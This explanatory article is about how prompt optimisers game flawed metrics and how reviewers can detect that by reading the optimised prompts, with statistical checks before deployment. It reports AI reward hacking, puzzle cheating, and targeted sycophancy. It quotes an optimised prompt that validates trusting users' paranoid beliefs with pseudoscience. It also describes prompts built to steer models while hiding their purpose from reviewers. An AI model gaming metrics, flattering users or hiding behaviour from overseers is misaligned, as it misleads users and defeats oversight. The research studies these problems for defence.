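A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, also tells the model to change as little as possible. A separate model, GPT-4.1, then decided which prompts were hacks:

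| | Flagged as hacks | Length compared with the original | Prompts that passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 12.8% | 1 | 0% (by selection) |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 times | **84.5%** |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | **31%** | **2.2 times** | 75.7% |

The main weakness is that only a model, GPT-4.1, flagged the prompts. It flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, including one that merely asked for a reply in English. It voted three times on each prompt and usually gave the same verdict, but it could have repeated the same mistake. It was told to examine every line and flag a prompt for any extra restriction on form meant to help it pass, so longer prompts had more chances to be flagged. TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's, which could explain some of the difference between their rates of 86% and 37%.

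Prompt hacking in this sense isn't always metric gaming, either. A response of 65 sentences does meet a minimum of 50, and a careful person might leave a similar margin. A restriction does harm when it makes the response worse in a way the checks don't measure, as the ban on apostrophes probably does. Singhal and colleagues say such restrictions lower the quality of responses, but they had people rate the prompts, not the responses. PrefPO-Minimal had the fewest hacks but also the fewest reliable prompts, so some of the extra restrictions may have been useful.

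The PrefPO paper suggests that the method adds fewer restrictions because it always rewrites the losing prompt, so changes don't pile up on a single version. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

### Whether a gain survives a change of judge

If an optimiser has exploited one judge's peculiarities, the gain should shrink when another judge scores the same program. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), using open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. They optimised prompts with a version of ProTeGi, using 60 questions for feedback and 240 to choose the prompt, and held out 2,541 for testing.

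They tuned prompts for four task models, once with scores from Qwen3-32B, a lenient judge, and once with scores from DeepSeek-V3, a strict one. Then they had each judge score the prompts tuned with the other. The table gives the gains over the exam benchmark's original prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task model | Tuned with lenient judge, scored by lenient | Tuned with lenient judge, scored by strict | Tuned with strict judge, scored by strict | Tuned with strict judge, scored by lenient |
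|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |
| Average | 5.73 | 6.66 | 4.22 | 3.07 |

All eight gains carried over to the other judge. Prompts tuned with the strict judge kept about three quarters of their average gain when the lenient judge scored them. Prompts tuned with the lenient judge gained more, on average, when the strict judge scored them. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to one judge.

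Agreement between two judges doesn't prove that the legal answers were better, because the judges can share a bias. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were also longer, and the judges sometimes remarked on the length without lowering the score. Those ten questions are the most favourable sample possible, and nobody with legal training graded a random sample of the test answers.

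The researchers recommend optimising with a lenient judge. They found that the strict judge flagged content that answers should have left out, which led to prompts full of prohibitions and rules about particular statutes. The lenient judge flagged omissions, which led to flexible outlines that suited many questions. This is plausible, but the experiment had only one judge of each kind, and the judges also differed in size and training. The lenient judge was also one of the four task models. Each combination had only one optimisation run, so some differences may be due to chance.

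Using several judges at once did not help in the one case tested, where a prompt for Qwen3-32B was tuned on the lowest score from a panel of judges. The prompt gained 0.99 points with the lenient judge and lost 0.78 with the strict one, and both changes are small enough to be noise. It is simpler for a developer to optimise with one judge and score the final prompt with another. If the gain disappears, the prompt was probably exploiting the first judge. Even if the gain remains, both judges may be rewarding the same irrelevant quality, such as length.

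### Whether strong optimisation must end in decline

On a pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law, task quality must eventually fall if the optimiser pushes the metric hard enough. Maier and colleagues come close to this view in their work on training general-purpose AI models, where they argue that decline is a plausible default under strong optimisation.

Maier and colleagues base their argument on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the highest-scoring candidates. A candidate can score extremely high because it is extremely good or because the metric greatly overrates it. If extreme quality is more common than extreme error, choosing higher-scoring candidates keeps improving quality. If extreme errors are more common, most of the top scorers are overrated, and a higher score stops predicting higher quality. In the worst case, quality falls as the score rises. Maier and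 colleagues think extreme errors are likely to be the more common of the two when goals are complex, because a metric leaves so many aspects of quality unmeasured. They add that nobody can find the turning point in advance.

Wahi replies that a metric can be wrong and still rank outputs correctly. If it adds 10 points to every output's score, each score is wrong but the best output still comes first, so choosing the highest-scoring output never does harm.

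A prompt optimiser compares average scores, so a metric that ranks individual answers correctly can still lead it to pick the worse prompt. Suppose one prompt produces two answers of quality 0.5 each, and another produces one of quality 0 and one of 0.9. The first prompt has the better average quality, at 0.5 against 0.45. A metric that squares the quality ranks all four answers correctly, but the average score is 0.25 for the first prompt and 0.405 for the second, so the optimiser picks the second. Adding a constant to the quality instead would not change which prompt has the higher average.

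If every candidate uses the judge's favourite phrase equally often, the more accurate one always gets the higher pass rate, so the judge is safe to optimise against even though it is wrong about most correct rationales. But once the optimiser can change how often the phrase appears, a program that is always wrong can get a higher pass rate than one that is always right. The amount of error in the metric therefore matters less than whether the optimiser can change something that the metric overvalues.

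Optimising against a metric can eventually reduce quality, but the evidence does not show that it must. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues say only that decline is plausible. Wahi cites 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a score kept rising while an independent measure of quality fell. Neither of Wahi's papers tracks both score and quality over a long search in prompt optimisation. In his vocabulary case, precision reportedly stayed level, and in the tax case, the program got worse.

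Even weak optimisation can exploit flaws in the metric. Comparing 30 prompts is a very weak search by the standards of the mathematical results, and Wahi's runs lasted about five rounds each. A proposer model that reads the judge's comments can find a flaw without trying thousands of candidates.

### Weights, selection and prompts

A developer can optimise against a metric by training the model's weights, by rewriting its prompt, or by selection, which means sampling several outputs and returning the one with the highest score. All three can exploit the same flaw. If a judge overrates long answers, training can make the model wordier, rewriting the prompt can add a request for more detail, and selection can return the wordiest sample.

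The methods differ in how easily they exploit a flaw in the metric. Selection can only return outputs the model already produces. If an exploit appears in one output out of 200, a batch of 16 samples has an 8% chance of containing it, and a batch of 100 has a 39% chance. A prompt can include an explicit instruction to use the exploit, which then applies to every later input, and training can also make a rare behaviour common.

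Wahi compares the methods with a calculation involving five possible outputs and no language model. At the start, the average quality is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, the metric overrates two rare, poor outputs. In the other, it overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table shows the resulting quality, partly recalculated from the probabilities and scores he publishes:

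| Method | Rare outputs overrated: best quality reached | Rare outputs overrated: quality at the strongest setting | Common output overrated: quality at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of probabilities (stands for training) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection from up to 4,096 samples | **0.68** | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited adjustment (stands for prompts) | 0.61 | **0.60** | 0.04 |

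The limited method did the least harm when the flaw was in rare outputs, because it couldn't concentrate on them, but the limit gave almost no protection when the flaw was in the common output. The table shows that the ranking of the methods depends on where the flaw is, but it can't be used to rank them, because real prompts may not be limited in the way the calculation assumes. Wahi's examples of prompt gaming in this paper come from his own field report, so the two are not independent evidence.

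#### Why a limit on edits does not limit behaviour

When developers train weights, they often add a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved from where they started. Let $\pi_p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the program with prompt $p$ gives output $y$ for input $x$. The divergence from the seed prompt is

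$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi_p(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_p(y \mid x)}{\pi_{p_0}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

It is zero if nothing has changed. The penalty subtracts $\beta D$ from the score, where $\beta$ sets its strength. If scores lie between 0 and 1, any version that beats the starting one after the penalty must have a divergence of at most $1/\beta$. Wahi shows that this also limits how much the proxy gap can change. If the metric's error on any output lies within a range of width $W$, then

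$$|g(p) - g(p_0)| \le W\sqrt{D(p)/2}$$

For the judge with the favourite phrase, the average error ranges from −0.7, for a correct rationale without the phrase, to +0.7, for a wrong one with it, so $W$ is 1.4. A cap of 0.02 on the divergence would limit the change in the gap to 14 points. The phrase could appear in at most about 28% of rationales, and this increased use would raise the pass rate only from 33% to 38%. The same cap would stop accuracy from rising above about 70%, because it restricts good changes as well as bad ones.

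Prompt optimisers usually limit the text instead, for example by capping the prompt's length or the number of edits per round. But adding the single sentence "Use the phrase in every rationale" raises phrase use from 20% to 100%, a divergence of at least $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$, or 80 times the cap on $D$. A page of extra text that repeats existing rules might change almost nothing. Limiting the number of edits therefore doesn't usefully bound $D$. Wahi adds that one edit can replace a long block of text, and that small edits accumulate over many rounds.

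Limits on the prompt's text are still useful because they leave less room for copied answers and make the prompt easier to check for exploits. But to limit behaviour, the developer has to measure it. With an open model, the developer can estimate the divergence from the output probabilities, but many hosted models don't provide them. A rough substitute is to run the old and new prompts on inputs the optimiser hasn't used, and compare simple features such as the length of the answers and the phrases that recur in them. In the example of the invented judge, this comparison would show that a phrase had gone from a fifth of the rationales to all of them.

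## Reading an optimised prompt for exploits

Comparing outputs can reveal that a program has started repeating a phrase, and the prompt can show why. If an optimiser has added "Use the phrase in every rationale", anyone who opens the saved file can find the instruction and delete it. If a model learns the same habit through training, the habit is stored in billions of numerical weights that nobody can read.

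Biddulph and Carroll (2026) develop this argument in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, which they updated in June 2026. A prompt optimiser does not change the model's weights, so whatever it learned must be in the prompt. If the prompt describes an exploit in plain English, a reader can recognise the exploit, remove it and keep the rest. Experiments are needed to test whether readers will recognise an exploit and whether deleting its description stops the behaviour.

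### The limits of reading a model's reasoning

Developers often check a trained model for gaming by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. This usually works for coding tasks, where an exploit such as ending the program before the tests run takes some planning. Biddulph and Carroll point out that a model can decide to flatter a user without writing about it. Some models answer without any written reasoning, and others may reason in text that people can't follow.

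A chain of thought also covers only the current question, so it may not reveal what the model would do on a rare input. If a reviewer finds gaming in a chain of thought, they can't remove the strategy by editing the text, because the strategy is in the model's weights.

### Three deliberately flawed metrics

Biddulph and Carroll built three tasks with metrics that reward bad behaviour:

| Task | What the model does | What the metric rewards |
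|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answers multiple-choice exam questions, half of which come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | Following the hint if there is one, and answering correctly if there isn't |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Advises simulated users who have false or speculative ideas, with access to notes on their past behaviour | Agreeing with users who trust AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical users |
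| Word Chain | Links words through familiar phrases (rock, roll, dice), then criticises its own chain | Claiming that every link is sound, because an LLM judge reads the criticism and may reject links with admitted flaws |

Hinted MMLU shows how strongly such a metric can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions correctly and earns one point for each answer that matches the metric's target. It scores about 40% if it ignores the hints, because correct answers to the hinted questions earn nothing. Following the hints raises its score to 90%, although only 40% of its answers are then correct.

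### Whether the prompts state the exploit

For each task, Biddulph and Carroll tuned prompts with GEPA and used reinforcement learning to train models on the same metric. They then compared cases with similar rates of gaming, checking whether the GEPA prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it.

Most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent gaming described the gaming. In all three tasks, trained models that gamed the metric about as much mentioned it less consistently. Biddulph's post about the study gives these rates in words rather than percentages, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

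The choice of tasks made exploits easier to find in the prompts than in the chains of thought. Biddulph and Carroll picked exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which are the hardest to catch in a chain of thought. The difference would probably be smaller on coding tasks.

The comparison is also between one prompt and many chains of thought. If only 10% of a trained model's responses mention its exploit, a reviewer who reads 30 of them still has a 96% chance of seeing at least one mention, so a low rate of mentions doesn't mean that a reviewer would miss the exploit. The prompt's advantage is that it is a single document that applies to every response, including responses to inputs that nobody has tested.

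Some prompts often led the program to game the metric even though their text didn't describe doing so. Finding an exploit in a prompt is good evidence that the metric rewards it, but finding none is weaker evidence that the program doesn't game the metric.

### The sycophancy prompt

The best example is a prompt that GEPA wrote for Targeted Sycophancy. It tells the model to look through its notes on the user and pick one of two responses:

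| | Sceptical user | Trusting user |
|---|---|---|
| Signs in the notes | Consults professionals, checks facts | Follows advice without review, rejects outside opinions |
| Instruction | "DEBUNK" | "VALIDATE" |
| What to cite | Psychology, stress, fatigue | Covert surveillance, quantum mechanics, energy |
| What to recommend | Therapy, for example | Encryption or shielding, for example |

The prompt includes a sample response to each kind of user. The sceptic, who thinks the tiles are tracking them, is told that no scientific evidence supports this and that a mental health professional could help. The trusting user is told, "You are not paranoid; your awareness is your defense."

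Readers don't need technical training to see what is wrong with these instructions. The chains of thought of the models trained with reinforcement learning revealed much less. They sometimes showed that the model didn't believe the user's idea, but very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll call the next step prompt sanitisation. They had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described the exploit. They then ran the task model with the edited prompt.

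After the deletion, the score on the flawed metric generally fell, gaming became less common, and performance on the intended task improved, which narrowed the proxy gap. This pattern is expected if the prompt had contained both an exploit and some useful advice.

The researchers could confirm this because they had designed the flaws. They knew which behaviour to count and had a separate measure of the intended performance. A developer who deletes a suspicious instruction will usually see only that the score has dropped, which could mean either that the instruction was an exploit or that it was useful.

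#### What remains of the sycophancy prompt

To illustrate the method, Biddulph and Carroll publish a shortened and sanitised version of the sycophancy prompt. It no longer mentions the notes or the two kinds of user. It tells the model to say that there is no scientific evidence, to cite psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and to make professional-sounding recommendations such as therapy. (In the experiments themselves, they did not combine shortening and sanitisation in this way.)

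Sanitisation removed the metric gaming, and this version treats everyone alike. It would still be a poor prompt for a real advice service, because its rule fits only the examples. All the simulated users had false or speculative ideas, so contradicting every one of them works well in the test. In a real service, the prompt would also contradict an employee who correctly suspects that the company tracks staff through their badges, and the reply would talk about stress and fatigue.

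#### Leftover phrases

In a few cases, the sanitising model removed the main description of the exploit but left text that still encouraged it. Gaming became less common without disappearing. Biddulph and Carroll describe three kinds of leftovers:

- **Examples.** A sample response that shows the exploit can teach it without any explanation.
- **A role.** Some hints in Hinted MMLU took the form of a fake Python script that seemed to grade the answer. A prompt that called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
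- **Vocabulary.** An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum", "Surveillance" and "RFID" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

The vocabulary is the easiest to miss. It is hard to reassure someone that their tiles aren't tracking them while using the words "surveillance" and "RFID", but in the published sycophancy prompt the list of jargon appears among the rules on style, next to instructions about bold type and tone. An editor looking for a rule about trusting users could easily take the list for harmless formatting advice.

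Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could notice such oddities, but they don't report testing this with human editors. A developer can at least run the sanitised prompt and count how often the exploit still occurs.

Exploits are particularly hard to spot when an optimiser tunes demonstrations. If every demonstration in the handbook program quotes "This handbook applies to all employees", the task model will probably quote it too, although no instruction mentions it. A reviewer would have to compare the demonstrations to find the pattern.

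### Making the prompt shorter

The sycophancy prompt was long, and most of it concerned greetings, bold type and paragraph structure. Biddulph and Carroll developed a method that automatically removes the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the metric. Here it left little more than how to recognise each kind of user and how to respond to them, which made the exploit much easier to see.

The shortening method keeps the text that raises the score on the flawed metric, so a shortened prompt is a useful summary of how the optimiser raised the score. It is less suitable for deployment because the method may remove instructions that matter but don't affect the score. For example, the handbook prompt might include an instruction to tell contractors that the leave policy doesn't apply to them, which the method could delete if the metric never checks for it. The company could look for exploits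 in the short version and then correct the full one.

### Using a trained model as a teacher

In two of the three tasks, no GEPA prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies are hard to put into words. A prompt optimiser also makes fewer, larger changes than weight training.

A teacher model, already trained on the same task with reinforcement learning, helped to partly close the gap. GEPA's proposer model used examples of the teacher's outputs to write better prompts. This helped even when the examples left out the teacher's chain of thought, so the method could work with a teacher whose reasoning is missing or unreadable.

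Developers can also investigate a model they have already trained by using it as the teacher. If the proposer model can write a prompt that reproduces the teacher's behaviour, the prompt is a readable hypothesis about what the teacher learned. It is only a hypothesis, because two models can produce similar outputs for different reasons. If the prompt still scores below the teacher, the teacher is also doing something that the prompt doesn't capture, which could be a harmless skill or a second exploit.

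### Gaming that the optimiser did not cause

An optimiser adds only the instructions needed to change the task model's behaviour. If the model already exploits the metric with the seed prompt, the optimised prompt need not mention the exploit.

This happened in an early version of Word Chain. The researchers had asked the model to judge each link "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but even before optimisation it often wrote no criticism at all. The metric rewarded this omission, so the prompt didn't need to encourage it. The researchers had to change the task to ask the model for as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. After this change, the model wrote honest criticism at the start of optimisation, which an optimiser could then learn to suppress.

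Finding no exploits in a prompt doesn't prove that the program isn't gaming the metric. Developers should also check the seed prompt's outputs for gaming before optimisation starts.

Deleting part of a prompt won't remove behaviour which that part didn't cause. The developer could add a prohibition instead, but this may not be enough. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzles, Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-Puzzle, each with built-in opportunities to cheat. Some prompts gave only the rules of the game, some also told the model to follow them, and others explicitly forbade hacking. Each stronger instruction reduced cheating in every model, but by less than the researchers had expected. There were only ten games for each combination of model, puzzle and type of prompt, so the results are better evidence that stronger instructions reduce cheating than of how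 much they reduce it.

### Readable prompts with unexpected effects

A reviewer can read the instructions in a prompt, but the prompt may affect the model in ways those instructions don't describe. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts that steer a model without describing the behaviour they produce. One aim was to make models choose option A on multiple-choice tests, whatever the question.

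The search works like an ordinary prompt optimiser with an extra filter. The proposer model writes prompts about things like tone, ritual or persona, and the filter rejects any that contain a term from a forbidden list.

The table shows how often four models chose option A on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The direct command was "Always pick the first answer". The last column comes from a variant of the search that produced mostly meaningless strings of characters:

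| Task model | Direct command | Readable prompt that hides its purpose | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 51.1% | **68.2%** | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3% | **63.9%** | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | **71.1%** | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2% | **99.7%** | 56.7% |

On the largest model, the indirect prompt worked almost every time and did better than the explicit command. Across three tests and four models, indirect prompts beat the command in 10 of 12 cases. A reviewer searching these prompts for an instruction about option A would not find one.

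More complicated behaviour was harder to hide in a prompt. Qwen3.5-27B answered maths problems with a prime number 65.7% of the time when told to directly, but 15.4% of the time with an indirect prompt. The sycophancy exploit is also complicated, since the model must classify the user and then choose between opposite responses. That may be one reason GEPA's prompt stated the exploit explicitly.

The option-A prompts also had some connection to their purpose. They dwelt so much on coming first that a suspicious reader might wonder why, which makes a careful reader a much stronger test than a filter for forbidden words.

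The biggest difference from ordinary optimisation is that Batorski and colleagues deliberately rejected prompts that stated their purpose. GEPA has no such rule, and the simplest way for a proposer model to get a behaviour is usually to ask for it. But a developer could create the same pressure by accident, for example by adding an automatic check that rejects any edit mentioning the judge or the metric. The check will catch exploits that are stated openly, and the optimiser will keep searching among those that aren't. To keep the prompt useful as evidence of exploits, it is safer to read it after the run than to reward the optimiser for passing an inspection.

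Even without a filter, the effect of readable text can be hard to foresee. In the reversed-metric experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, a reader would have noticed the odd trivia about honey and dolphins, but probably wouldn't have predicted that it makes a model end its maths answers with a placeholder. Wahi notes that the same instruction can affect different inputs differently. He treats reading an edit and testing its outputs as separate checks, because an edit that looks reasonable can still do harm.

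Some exploits also look like good advice. The handbook prompt might include the instruction "quote the sentence that says who the policy covers". Such sentences are easy to find and copy exactly, so the model earns the points for a real quotation without supporting its answer. To recognise the problem, a reviewer would need to know how the metric scores quotations and look at some of the answers.

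### Long prompts and missing rules

A reviewer has to read the whole prompt carefully, because a single harmful line may be among dozens of sensible ones. Optimisers often write a lot, as Chen and Singhal and colleagues both found.

An exploit can also be harder to spot in a program with several modules, because it can be split between prompts. In the handbook program, the query instruction might say to include the handbook's introduction in every search, and the answer instruction might say to quote the most general passage available. Each instruction has an innocent explanation, but together they produce the same irrelevant quotation every time. Biddulph and Carroll expect programs with several model calls to be about as easy to inspect as single prompts, but they tested only single prompts.

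A reviewer who reads only the final prompt also can't see what the optimiser has removed. In Wahi's contract-review case, the optimiser deleted correct rules about tax clauses because of a wrong label, and nothing in the resulting prompt would have looked objectionable. The deletion is obvious only when a reviewer compares the prompt with the earlier version, so the company should save the seed prompt and review every change from it, including deletions.

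The comparison shows what changed but not why. *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticises GEPA for this, calling its search a black box whose edits aren't labelled with the problem they are meant to fix. The paper's alternative, VISTA, first proposes a labelled explanation for the failures and then rewrites the prompt to test it. Given a defective seed prompt that scored 23.81% on GSM8K, GEPA lowered accuracy to 13.50%, while VISTA raised it to 87.57%. VISTA also restarts its search at random, so the improvement may not come from the labels.

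Labels would still save a reviewer time. An edit labelled "the judge prefers this phrase" needs immediate attention, while the reviewer can check one labelled "the search missed the chapter on leave" against the failed searches. But a model writes the labels, and it may be wrong about why an edit raised the score.

### Repairing the metric

Reading an optimised prompt also helps developers find faults in the metric. Biddulph and Carroll suggest running a prompt optimiser on a task before training a model on it, and fixing any flaw that the prompt reveals. If the prompt instructs the model to follow hints, the questions contain hints that the developer can remove. If it instructs the model to praise its own word chains, the developer should give the judge the chain without the commentary.

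This use doesn't require finding every exploit, since each repair improves the metric. It also avoids some of the trouble with leftover phrases. If the handbook company finds an instruction to quote the same sentence in every answer and simply deletes it, the next run may well produce it again in other words. The company can instead change the metric to check that the quotation supports the answer, then compile again from the original seed prompt, so that the instruction no longer raises the score.

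## Deciding whether to deploy an optimised program

Suppose the handbook company has repaired its metric, compiled the program again and found no exploit in the new prompts. On the 240 validation questions, the share of answers marked correct rose from 70% with the seed prompts to 82% with the new ones. The company can't decide from these scores whether to replace the program staff already use, because the optimiser used the same scores to pick the new prompts, which biases their result upwards.

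The company can run seven checks, in this order:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score on an untouched test set | Memorised answers, lucky selection | Flaws in the metric, changes in the data |
| 2. Paired comparison with the seed prompts | Gains that could be chance, good answers that the new prompts break | Flaws in the metric |
| 3. Repeated runs with different seeds | A result that depends on one lucky run | An exploit that every run finds |
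| 4. A second measure that the optimiser never saw | Gains specific to the first metric | Biases that both measures share |
| 5. Human review of a sample | Bad answers that both measures accept | Rare failures |
| 6. Questions from a different source | Rules that fit only the original kind of question | Kinds of question that nobody collected |
| 7. A rerun when the task model changes | Prompts that suited only the old model | Model updates that the provider doesn't announce |

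Human review comes after the automatic measures because people's time costs more, and a program that has already failed doesn't need it.

### The test score and the paired comparison

On the 100 test questions, the seed prompts get 70 right and the compiled program gets 76. The gain is half of what the validation set showed. Both programs answered the same questions, so the company can compare them one by one:

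| | Compiled program right | Compiled program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompts right | 62 | 8 |
| Seed prompts wrong | 14 | 16 |

The new prompts repaired 14 answers and broke eight. The other 78 questions don't help to rank the programs, because both got them right or both got them wrong. If the two programs were equally good, each of the 22 changed answers would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's exact test calculates how often 22 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8:

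$$p = 2\sum_{k=14}^{22}\binom{22}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{22} \approx 0.29$$

Two equally good programs would produce a split this uneven 29% of the time, so the test neither establishes a gain nor rules one out. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3 to +15 points.

With many changed answers, a chi-squared approximation works well. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the same test to compare detectors of machine-written text, and switches to the exact version when there are fewer than 25 changed answers.

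A common mistake is to compare 70% with 76% as if they came from two separate sets of questions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares prompts for classifying documents, calls an unpaired test invalid and less powerful when the prompts are tested on the same documents. For the handbook, the standard error of the gain is 4.7 points if the company pairs the answers and 6.3 if it doesn't. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends pairing, since the extra precision requires no extra data.

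### What a larger test set would add

If the new prompts kept repairing 14% of answers and breaking 8%, a larger test set would give these results:

| Test questions | Repaired | Broken | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 8 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 28 | 16 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 42 | 24 | 0.04 |

Because the counts will vary by chance, 300 questions would give the company only about a 50% chance of a p-value below 0.05. It would need about 500 for an 80% chance. Smaller differences require more data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* could resolve differences between prompts down to 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points with 1,001 documents, and down to about 0.35 points with 38,377.

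The company can save some labelling by running both programs on new staff questions and grading only those where the answers differ in substance. It should decide in advance how many questions to use. If it keeps adding questions and stops as soon as p drops below 0.05, its chance of finding a gain that doesn't exist will be above 5%.

### Reading the eight broken answers

A person can read eight answers in a few minutes and learn things that a larger test set wouldn't show. All eight might concern part-time staff, which would suggest that a new rule ignores them. The differences might be harmless changes in wording, or one answer might wrongly tell an employee that she has missed a deadline.

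Some of the eight answers counted as broken may be correct. If reviewers decide that the judge was wrong to fail three of them, the split becomes 14 to 5 and p falls to 0.06. But the judge may also have passed wrong answers. If two of the 14 repaired answers are wrong as well, the split becomes 12 to 5 and p rises to 0.14. The reviewers should therefore read all 22 changed answers, without knowing which program wrote which.

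The company doesn't need a p-value below 0.05 to deploy the new prompts. That threshold is a convention for research claims, and the best estimate is still a gain of six points. If the eight broken answers are minor and the new program costs about the same to run, switching is a reasonable bet, as long as nobody reports the gain as proven. If any of those answers could cost an employee money, the company should keep the old program until it has fixed the fault.

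Optimisation can also change running costs. In the deep-research study by Lumer and colleagues, the optimised agent used about 32% more tokens per question than the original, mostly because it retrieved more material. It took no longer to answer, though the researchers timed only six questions with each prompt.

### How many answers change beneath an average

The handbook's pattern of repairs and breakages is common. In October 2026, Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tracked individual answers before and after prompt optimisation. GPT-5 rewrote the prompts in up to three rounds, using small training and validation sets, and two smaller models ran them. These are their test results, with the exact McNemar test applied to the published counts in the last column:

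| Task | Task model | Questions | Accuracy before and after | Repaired | Broken | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 53.3% → 50.0% | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Removing private details (PUPA) | GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 55.3% → 65.8% | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| Removing private details (PUPA) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 44.7% → 71.1% | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Following precise rules (IFBench) | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 40.5% → 45.2% | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
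| Following precise rules (IFBench) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 42.9% → 66.7% | 12 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Identifying hearsay evidence | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Identifying hearsay evidence | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 71.4% → 73.5% | 7 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions in six subjects (MMLU) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 | 23 | 0.34 |
| Exam questions in six subjects (MMLU) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 81.0% → 83.3% | 17 | 8 | 0.11 |

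Accuracy rose in seven of the nine rows, but only two of the gains are statistically significant. On the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, 17 of the 49 answers changed, but the number of correct answers fell by only one. In five rows, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change in correct answers.

Some answers would have changed without any edit, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at its least random setting. Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on the same 42 IFBench questions, and one outcome changed, compared with ten after optimisation. This was a single rerun with a different seed prompt, but it suggests the edits caused most of the changes.

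The paper also compares validation and test gains over 17 runs that produced a new prompt. On average, validation accuracy rose by 7.9 points and test accuracy by 5.2, about 66% as much. (The paper's conclusion gives 61%, which doesn't match its averages.) Validation accuracy improved in 12 of the runs, but in three of those, test accuracy fell by one question.

Telling the proposer model which answers its last edit repaired and which it broke can make the search steadier without producing a better program. Mitra and Mahmud tried this on the hearsay task, with five runs that included the extra information and five that didn't. The information reduced the number of training answers that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1, but test accuracy still fell by more than five points both with and without it.

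### How test questions leak into the optimiser

Once someone at the company has read the broken answers and edited the prompt to fix them, the test set is no longer independent of the prompt. The edited prompt will do better on those eight questions whether or not it does better on others, so the company needs new questions to test it.

Mitra and Mahmud measured how large this effect can be. Using an earlier version of their optimiser on the hearsay task, they ran it once with 64 test examples held out and once with the same 64 supplied as feedback:

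| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples held out | 44 of 64 (68.8%) | 47 of 64 (73.4%) |
| Test examples used as feedback | not reported separately | 61 of 64 (95.3%) |

The program looked nearly perfect when the optimiser used the test examples as feedback. The held-out run suggests the same method added about three correct answers. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 14 answers.

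Test data can also leak gradually. If the company tests a program, rejects it, compiles another and tests that on the same 100 questions, it has started to choose by test score. After several attempts, the test set has become a second validation set. The company should record each use of the test questions and, if it has used them more than once or twice, collect new ones before making a final decision.

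Testing on clean data can also reveal a loss that doesn't appear in the validation score. Lumer and colleagues ran GEPA twice with feedback reduced to a single number. The validation score rose by 0.040 on average, while the score on 120 questions about new topics fell by 0.021. The size of the loss is uncertain with only two runs, but a developer who looked only at validation would have deployed a prompt that showed no benefit on new topics.

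### Repeating the runs

Chance enters in two places. The task model may answer the same question differently next time, and the optimiser may find a different prompt.

To deal with the variation in answers, the company can turn off DSPy's cache, run both programs several times on the test questions and average the results for each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this resampling. Three runs on 100 questions still cover only 100 questions, so treating the 300 answers as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

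To see how much the result depends on chance in the optimiser, the company has to compile the program again with different random seeds, as Lumer and colleagues did in their three runs. Many answers can get worse even when the average clearly improves. In the first of those runs, 287 of the 500 test answers improved, 147 got worse and 66 stayed the same.

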